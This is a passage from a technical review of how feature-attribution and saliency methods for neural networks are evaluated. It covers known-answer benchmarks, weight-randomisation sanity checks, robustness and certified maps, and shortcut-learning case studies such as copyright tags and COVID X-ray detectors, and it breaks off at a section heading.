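Attribution can also score features inside the model. Researchers can then change a feature directly and compare the effect with its score. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran this comparison on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They then trained a small classifier, or probe, that used these features to predict whether a film review was positive, and scored 116 features by their contribution to the probe's output.

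For the intervention, they increased one feature at a time and measured the change in the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". The rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of this change was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for integrated gradients. For gradient times input, it was 0.197, which was not statistically significant.

The SHAP scores came from DeepSHAP, which uses the probe's weights, so the near tie doesn't compare black-box with white-box access. The correlations could also be low even if the attributions are accurate, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output, and GPT-2 may rely on different features.

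SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, much higher than their correlations with the interventions, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right. None of the three predicted whether a feature would push the output towards "wonderful" or "awful".

With a linear probe, the probe's weights predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.410, compared with −0.054 for SHAP and integrated gradients. These two methods give each feature the same score here, which is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in a background sample. Both sets of reviews come from the same dataset, so this difference is small and its sign may be largely chance. The problem comes from averaging signed scores over many reviews, and single-review scores predicted direction better.

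*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking attention heads and other components on models including Llama and Qwen. Integrated gradients and AttnLRP again had similar scores. On easy science questions with a Llama model, they scored 1.12 and 0.99, where higher is better. The paper's own method, which learns masks over the components, scored 3.29 and also beat both on the other nine tasks.

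## Tests in which the right answer is known

In tests where researchers knew which features a model should have used, white-box methods ranged from largely right to worse than chance. Some of these tests also included LIME and SHAP, which sometimes beat the white-box methods. The ranking depended heavily on how the researchers defined the right answer.

A known answer can come from an artificial scene in which one object determines the correct output, a model simple enough for people to read its weights, or an outline of the object in a photograph. An outline is the weakest source because it shows where the object is, not what the model used. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep. If such a classifier relies on grass even when sheep are present, an accurate attribution would mark the grass and score badly against an outline of the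 sheep.

Artificial data can also mislead. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset with four features, A to D, in which only A and B determine the label. If C is correlated with A, and D with B, a model may use C and D instead and still be accurate. An attribution that highlights C and D would then count as wrong in the test, even though it describes the model correctly. The data must therefore be designed so that a model can be accurate only by using the intended features.

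### Questions about artificial scenes

CLEVR-XAI, which Arras and colleagues built in 2020, comes close to meeting this condition. Each of its 10,000 pictures shows 3 to 10 simple shapes at random positions on a plain grey floor. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object fits the description, and the software that drew the scene supplies its exact outline. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the researchers tested the attributions for those answers.

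The two main measures were relevance mass and a rank measure. Relevance mass is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target object. If the target has n pixels, the rank measure is the share of the map's n highest-scored pixels that lie on the target. The last column of the table gives the relevance mass on all objects together.

| Method | Mass on the target | Top pixels on the target | Mass on any object |
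|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

All of these are white-box methods, and the study shows how much they differ, even on the same network and questions. It didn't test LIME, SHAP or RISE, so it can't show whether white-box methods are more precise than black-box ones.

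These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of most methods and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then reported the combination that scored highest on the test itself. Someone explaining an ordinary network can't tune a method this way, because they don't know the right answer. SmoothGrad, for example, did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 5%. Its relevance mass would have been at least 0.10 lower with no more than 100 copies and the noise level of 10% or more that its designers recommend.

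Integrated gradients was even more sensitive to its settings. It scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black baseline, well below the plain gradient. The floor and the average colour are both grey, so with the average colour as the baseline, the floor gets scores near zero however the network uses it. These scores happen to be correct here because the floor carries no information, but this means that the 0.97 in the last column is partly due to the choice of baseline.

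For LRP, the best variant used the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the special rule for pixels in the first layer. The variant that used the epsilon rule in every layer did very poorly. This fits the low score for gradient times input, which is nearly the same method.

Almost all the relevance that integrated gradients placed outside the target fell on other objects. Some of that may be correct, since the network has to distinguish the tiny cyan sphere from, say, a large one. The network might also infer an object's shape from its shadow, so Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The scores barely changed (0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for integrated gradients). But the network still has to find the right object before it can identify the colour, so this check doesn't show how much relevance the other objects should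 get.

Grad-CAM's very low score probably has two causes. The network has several more layers after its last feature maps, which can make averaging the gradients unreliable, and many of the objects are small compared with the cells of a coarse grid. On large targets, the share of Grad-CAM's top pixels that fell on the object rose from 0.17 to 0.55. The plain gradient also improved on large targets, with a relevance mass of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for integrated gradients and 0.91 for LRP.

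The order of the methods stayed much the same on complex questions, which involve comparisons and spatial relations. This order contradicts the 2019 study that introduced the remove-and-retrain test, which found integrated gradients no better than a random ranking. Arras and colleagues suspect that retraining takes that test too far from the original network. Their own test leaves the network and the pictures unchanged.

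### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated pictures of 50 imaginary bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can draw the same bird with any of these parts missing. The 50,000 training images include incomplete birds, so deleting a part doesn't produce the kind of unfamiliar picture that weakens removal tests on photographs.

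The correct score for a part is how much the logit drops when that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues sum the attribution over each part and correlate these sums with the measured drops. This assumes that each part acts independently, which they acknowledge may not be true of a real network, so the test can miss redundant parts.

Another of their measures allows for redundancy. Suppose only one species has both a curved beak and a red tail, and the same species is the only one with both a curved beak and blue wings. Either pair is enough to identify it, and an accurate network must use at least one sufficient set of parts. An explanation gets a full score if it highlights the beak and the wings, or the beak and the tail. It gets half if it highlights the beak and the feet.

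The researchers applied their measures to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including perturbation methods that need only the model's outputs. As in the single-patch test on photographs, queries alone are enough to get the right scores, but here the user must also be able to redraw the scene. LIME and RISE can only cover regions of a finished picture.

### Models whose weights can be read

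A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues trained such models on real data and used the weights as the right answer. The table shows the share of each method's top features that were also top features according to the weights, for a credit dataset (HELOC) and an income dataset (Adult).

| Method | Credit | Income |
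|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.924 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.359 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.363 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.188 |

Three white-box methods score perfectly or almost perfectly, and LIME is close behind. A fourth white-box method, gradient times input, does about as badly as SHAP. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights, so the plain gradient can hardly fail this test. Gradient times input and SHAP also take the feature's value into account, which counts as an error in this test. The score for integrated gradients implies that the software left out the standard formula's final multiplication by the change in the feature, which would also have brought in the feature's value.

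A second test on the same models perturbed the highest-scored features and measured the change in the predicted probability. LIME's errors made no practical difference in this test. LIME tied with the plain gradient on the credit data (0.076) and narrowly beat it on the income data (0.126 to 0.124).

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, also used logistic regression but defined the right answer differently. They explained the log-odds of the prediction, which is a plain sum:

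ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The right score for feature i is its term in this sum, wᵢxᵢ. For F = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), x₂ is therefore more important, whereas in *OpenXAI* x₁ would be. Gradient times input would be perfect here by definition, though it did badly in *OpenXAI*.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested only black-box methods. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 5,000 samples on 20 datasets, and a simpler method that replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows of the data. The table shows the average rank correlation with the right scores for three ways of rescaling the features.

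| Rescaling | LIME | KernelSHAP | Replacing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised (average becomes 0) | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Robust scaling | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |

These results are weak for models this simple. The choice of rescaling also determines whether LIME or KernelSHAP performs better, although it hardly affects the accuracy of the models' predictions.

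Part of the reason may be that wᵢxᵢ depends on what counts as zero. Suppose that each year of age adds 0.1 to the log-odds and the applicant is 40. If zero means an age of 0, age contributes 4. If the data are centred on an average age of 45, it contributes −0.5, and the constant w₀ makes up the difference. The predictions are identical, but the "right" score changes sign. This can't be the full explanation, because KernelSHAP compares a feature with typical values and so should have done best on standardised data, but it didn't. The researchers have no firm explanation.

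Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network has one behaviour that might be hard for an attribution method to explain. In one network, a yes/no feature cancels another's effect, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, the output depends on a feature whose value is zero, such as a heart rate of 0. Because the researchers know exactly what each network does, they can blame a wrong score on the method. The package also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements a method.

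*XAI-Units* tests LIME and KernelSHAP as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. But results on the heart-rate test depend mostly on the baseline, as in the blood sugar example. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP must both assign the heart rate an attribution of zero.

### The Pointing Game

For photographs, the most common test with a supposedly known answer is the Pointing Game, which measures the share of images whose highest-scored pixel lies on the object.

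Black-box methods can do very well on such tests. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports scores of 0.965 for KernelSHAP and 0.926 for LIME, both with 80 superpixels. Among white-box methods, SmoothGrad scored 0.789, integrated gradients 0.635 and the plain gradient 0.556.

The broadest recent comparison is *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 benchmark. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs. They drew a box around each object and counted any pixel inside the box as a hit. The boxes cover 59% of the photograph on average, and a random point scored 0.61. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all eight networks.

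| Method | Access | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Occlusion | Black-box | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| RISE | Black-box | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
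| Plain gradient | White-box | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| AttnLRP | White-box | – | 0.83 | – | – |

White-box and black-box methods are mixed throughout the ranking. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, LIME came second to Grad-CAM, while integrated gradients barely beat a random point. LIME was also the most dependable method, scoring at least 0.80 on every network. Small differences in score mean little, because Nishankar and colleagues' later paper on HiLRP gives AttnLRP 0.78 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.83 here.

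LIME probably benefits from its superpixels. The Pointing Game uses only the highest-scoring pixel, so one noisy background pixel can spoil an otherwise good gradient map, whereas LIME gives its highest score to a whole region. SmoothGrad also suggests that noise hurts the plain gradient, since averaging the noise away raised the score on ViT-B/16 from 0.65 to 0.85.

Grad-CAM has the highest average here, although it came last in CLEVR-XAI. When objects are large and central, a coarse blob in roughly the right place is enough to score well. But on EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point. In that network's form of attention, every position draws on the whole image, and the researchers found that its final feature maps were much flatter than Swin's, so the peak of Grad-CAM's map often lands away from the object.

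The methods' rankings varied greatly between networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A result from one network is therefore weak evidence about which method to use on another.

### Outlines instead of boxes

Nishankar and colleagues also replaced the boxes with exact outlines of the objects and measured the share of the attribution inside them. A random map would score 0.18. On three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect 1.00 in the Pointing Game, it scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on this measure.

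Grad-CAM also lost some of its lead. It was still clearly ahead on ViT-B/16, scoring 0.56 against 0.44 for the next best method, Grad-CAM++. But VarGrad matched or beat it on five of the eight networks and had a slightly higher average (0.50 against 0.49). VarGrad gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero, so its top place in a localisation test is a good reason not to treat localisation as precision.

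The researchers computed this measure only for gradient and class activation methods, so it is unknown whether LIME's results would still be strong with outlines instead of boxes.

### Stability, cost and faithfulness in the same benchmark

The benchmark also measured how much each map changed when the picture changed slightly. RISE, a black-box method, had the best average rank, and LIME ranked significantly lower. On ViT-B/16, the largest relative change was 0.19 for RISE, 1.11 for integrated gradients, 1.68 for LIME and 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ with its unstable formula. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, changed least (0.09), but its maps were nearly flat and located objects barely better than a random point would.

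LIME's maps were the most concentrated and RISE's the most spread out. The researchers warn against reading this as a difference in quality, because a method that scores a few large regions looks more concentrated than one that scores every pixel.

White-box methods were generally faster. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, AttnLRP 57 and integrated gradients 480, compared with 670 for RISE, 1,488 for LIME and about 11,000 for occlusion. The short times are only a rough guide, since SmoothGrad was measured as faster than the plain gradient even though it has to compute many gradients.

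Two further measures were meant to test faithfulness directly. One of them, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output. Every method's average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, which is almost no relationship, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each set contained only 224 values, and hiding less than 1% of a picture may have too little effect on the output. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these standard settings.

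The other measure, faithfulness estimate, hides 448 values at a time. On this measure, the plain gradient had the highest average over the eight networks (0.14) and LIME the lowest (−0.07), almost the reverse of their places in the Pointing Game. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after a correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055), and the same method could score well on one network and below zero on another. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every attribution score before calculating the measure, so evidence against a class counted the same as evidence for it.

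## Tests that scramble the network or slightly change the input

Some white-box methods produce almost the same map after researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, so their maps can't explain what those weights contribute. Black-box methods avoid this fault because they compute every score from the network's outputs. Tests that slightly change the input separate the two groups less clearly. In a 2025 test of 12 methods, LRP (white-box) and RISE (black-box) best balanced stability and accuracy.

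### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map is useless for debugging a network if it doesn't depend on the network's weights. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer. The table shows the results for Inception v3.

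| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed clearly |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The signs changed almost at once, but the absolute values still showed the object |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |

The result in the middle row depends on whether one keeps the signs of the values in the maps. The rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the unsigned maps after many layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues show that a picture stays recognisable even when multiplied by random numbers.

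A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so its accuracy on new ones is no better than chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave very different maps for this network and a normally trained one. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0 when applied to the network trained on shuffled labels.

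Guided backpropagation did fail, but the original results probably exaggerated the failure. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the method's maps identical when the early layers changed. In their own tests, the maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, even though that is enough to scramble the predictions.

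### Why a map can resemble an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, but its output looks much like a guided backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to how convolutional networks are built. They analyse a network with one small filter, followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the filter compute ReLU(2 × pixel − next pixel) at each position, and let the middle of the row contain the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. Every ReLU is on except the one at the edge, where 2 × 1 − 3 is negative. Each pixel normally has a slope of 2 − 1 = 1, because it enters one sum with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −1. The two pixels at the edge each lose one of these terms, so the slopes are

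1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1.

The edge stands out although the filter has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation gives the same scores here, since no negative signals reach the ReLUs.

In deeper networks, the plain gradient loses much of this outline, while guided backpropagation keeps it. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concludes that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, independently of the network's decision. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that such maps represent the input information used in the decision and do not score the inputs.

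### LRP rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a related fault in LRP's positive-only rule, which passes a neuron's relevance back in positive shares. Repeated mixing in these shares evens out any differences.

Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the split is 0.7 to 0.3 after one layer and 0.505 to 0.495 after five. If it starts at the right neuron, the split after five layers is 0.495 to 0.505. Only the starting point differs between classes, so the final maps for different classes are almost the same.

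Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron instead passed 150% to the neuron below it and −50% to the other, the difference between the two would double at every layer.

Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of positive shares converge in this way under fairly general conditions, then tested the prediction on 200 photographs. On VGG-16, the positive-only maps of the same picture for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2, its most common setting, also converged, despite its negative shares. A larger α reduced this convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy.

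Two of the propagation methods they tested did not converge. LRP's basic rule avoided this because it equals gradient times input, and DeepLIFT avoided it because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They note that Grad-CAM, methods based on the unmodified gradient, and black-box methods such as LIME and SHAP can't have this problem.

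A common remedy is to use the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this let the later layers change how much relevance each region received, but not which details stood out within it. The remedy didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50.

The loss isn't always serious. LRP did best in CLEVR-XAI with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers, and it could hardly have found the right objects if its maps had not depended on the questions. A map may do well on that test by highlighting the right region, even if the detail within the region is unreliable.

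### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. The usual similarity measure depends on how closely brightness varies together in the maps from before and after randomization. Brightness in two maps of pure noise is unrelated, so a method that returned random scores would get nearly the best possible result. The plain gradient is noisy in deep networks, which gives it an undeserved advantage.

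Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so the grass should score zero both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in the first are ten times as large. If random weights give the first group a positive total, the second group outweighs it at most about 3% of the time, by their formula.

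Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits remained strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also change very little.

They also compared the randomisation test with a removal test on 1,000 photographs, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scored regions. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the removal test, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test. This is good evidence that the two tests measure different things, but it doesn't restore confidence in guided backpropagation, which also did well in Kavak and Wachinger's deletion test even though its maps barely depended on the class.

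Test results also depend on the choice of task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test that guided backpropagation passed. The test uses images that combine several objects, so a class-specific map has to look different from a generic one.

### Revised versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, to reduce the effect of noise in the map. Gradient methods did worse under this version, while the scores for guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely changed. The largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains some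 of the original ranking but not most of it.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network and calculates

(ξ(new map) − ξ(old map)) / ξ(old map)

where ξ is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they spread over the range of possible values. A random network should give a more disordered map, so a larger increase is better. Guided backpropagation rose above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure.

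This version also has a weakness, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each score and not on where they are. A map's high scores could move from the dog to the background without changing the result. LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad still sometimes did worse than random scores. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests, with 1 as a perfect score. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in different settings, and the revised versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74.

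All the methods they tested changed at least somewhat when the network did, so all passed the yes/no version of the test, which is the version Binder and colleagues endorse. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise calls the test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Researchers still apply it to new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). If a map fails the test, that is a good reason to reject it as an explanation of the trained network. Passing rules out only complete independence from the weights, and random noise also passes.

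The failures came from changing the rules of the backward pass, and this is the most important result for comparing white-box and black-box methods. Access to the weights makes such changes possible, but some of them discard the information that this access was supposed to provide.

### Small changes to the input

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that an invisibly small change to the input can drastically alter an explanation map while the prediction stays the same. For gradient methods, the reason is curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A function can be almost flat overall and still have a slope that changes quickly.

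The one-feature model F(x) = 0.5x + sin(100x)/100 is a steady rise with a tiny ripple on top. Moving x from 0 to 0.031 raises the output by only 0.016, but the slope falls from 1.5 to −0.5, so the feature's gradient score changes sign. ReLU networks have kinks instead of curves, but many kinks close together have the same effect.

Averaging the slope over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, removes most of the ripple. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the averaged slope of F always lies between 0.489 and 0.511, close to the steady trend of 0.5. However, averaging would also hide a real effect narrower than the noise.

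People can also exploit this kind of instability on purpose, in both white-box and black-box methods. Sixt and colleagues cite one study in which researchers manipulated Grad-CAM's maps and another in which researchers concealed a classifier's bias from LIME and SHAP. Anani and colleagues add that existing defences, such as training that stabilises gradients or more robust sampling for LIME and SHAP, mostly lack guarantees. An auditor should therefore be wary of any map from someone who controls the model and has an interest in the result.

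### Certified maps

Anani and colleagues developed a way to guarantee that parts of a map are stable. It works with any attribution method:

1. Reduce the map to two values, 1 for the highest-scored K% of pixels and 0 for the rest.
2. Repeat this for 100 copies of the image with random noise.
3. Certify a pixel if, with 99.9% confidence, it would get the same value in more than 75% of all such copies. Leave the others undecided.

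A change to the image cannot alter a certified pixel if it is smaller than the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75), where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15, R is 0.10.

They applied this to 12 methods on four convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using 100 photographs. At the pixel level, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. The other backpropagation methods, including integrated gradients, had almost none. Occlusion was much less stable than RISE, although both are black-box methods.

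A stable map can still highlight the wrong pixels, so the researchers also tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place. They put four photographs of different classes in a grid and generated an explanation for one class. For the top 10% of pixels, nearly all the certified pixels from LRP, RISE and occlusion were in the correct photograph. Deleting the certified pixels of LRP and RISE also caused the steepest initial drops in the network's confidence. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation were very stable when computed at the last layer, but located the class no better than chance.

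LRP and RISE therefore had the best overall balance, though the researchers didn't run LRP on the transformer or test LIME or SHAP. The guarantee covers only the smoothed two-valued map, not the original scores, and R limits the total change over the whole image. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 spread evenly alters each value by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one brightness level.

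### When an attribution should change

Stable attributions are only desirable if the network itself is stable. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual robustness scores largely ignore changes in the network's output, so they penalise an attribution method for correctly reflecting a change in the network's behaviour. Suppose a small change to the input lowers a logit from 10 to 6 without changing the predicted class. With a baseline output of 0, the attributions from integrated gradients must now add up to 6 instead of 10, and a conventional robustness score would count this difference as a fault.

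A network's predictions can be very sensitive to slight changes in the input. In one example, adding random values of up to 0.05 to the pixels changed the predicted class in about half of the copies of the image, and adding values of up to 0.06 changed it in 85%.

Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare attributions only between images that are close to each other and have similar logits for the predicted class. They train a generator to produce such images for each picture. On digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, their score ranked the attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and poorly trained networks. An older score ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained photograph network and fourth on the poorly trained one.

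Their argument is sound, but their experiments apply it loosely. They let the logits differ by as much as 5, which can still allow the justified changes they want to exclude. A consistent ranking can also be wrong. SmoothGrad came second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of features. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but had higher fidelity.

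## Studies of people and of systems in use

Attribution maps have helped researchers discover that image classifiers gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. In the two best-known cases below, the researchers used white-box methods and confirmed their findings by editing images and checking the outputs, which needs only black-box access. In controlled experiments, ordinary users gained much less from the maps. In the one experiment that tested both kinds of method, a black-box method helped people about as much as most of the white-box methods did.

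### Horses and copyright tags

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier, so the test results gave no reason to suspect either.

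The network's LRP map marked the horse and rider, while the other classifier's marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The researchers then searched the dataset and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Apparently nobody had noticed them in the years the benchmark had been widely used.

The researchers confirmed the finding with two edits. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face.

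This is good evidence that LRP can reveal a flaw nobody suspects, but weaker evidence that finding it required white-box access. Removing the tag changed the prediction, so occlusion would probably have highlighted the tag too.

White-box access mattered more when the researchers analyzed the whole dataset instead of single photographs. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), shrinks the LRP maps to a common size and groups similar ones, so a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags on upright photographs, and tags on wide ones.

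SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads other images at the edges. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding, and its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the images differently. SpRAy could in principle group black-box maps as well, but it needs a map for every image, and LRP produces each map with only one backward pass.

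The choice of white-box method mattered too. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a network as it learned Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Skilled players dig a tunnel at the side to get the ball behind the wall. The LRP scores on the tunnel rose as the network learned this strategy, but maps of the plain gradient never marked the tunnel.

### COVID-19 detectors

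Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar detectors on the same kind of data. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The detectors did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

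To find out why, the researchers used expected gradients, with COVID-negative X-rays as baselines. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked arrows, image edges, shoulders and the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained image generators to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the letters and the edges.

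Here, too, the researchers checked the maps by editing images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million and divided those for the positive one by about 280. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. In each test, no more than 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

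Testing the detectors at other hospitals would not have revealed every shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data too, so a detector could rely on position and still score well there. This is a strong reason to use explanations as well as accuracy tests.

Maps of important regions also can't reveal a shortcut that depends on the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts are a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically usable models.

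### Maps beside radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well saliency maps locate what a radiologist would point to. They used 668 X-rays and ten types of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a medical device. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

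The researchers tested six white-box methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP) and one black-box method, occlusion. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its maps overlapped the reference outlines about a quarter less than the second group of radiologists' outlines did. Its highest-scored pixel also fell inside the reference outline about 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes, which a coarse grid can't trace. On two of the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists'.

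Occlusion's result is weak evidence about black-box methods in general, because the researchers hid squares of 40 by 40 pixels, which divide a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray into only 64 parts.

Like other localisation tests, the study can't show how precise any of the methods was. The network classified devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well (0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet Grad-CAM's highest-scored pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that the network, the map or both could be at fault. They conclude that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

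### Noticing a cue nobody mentioned

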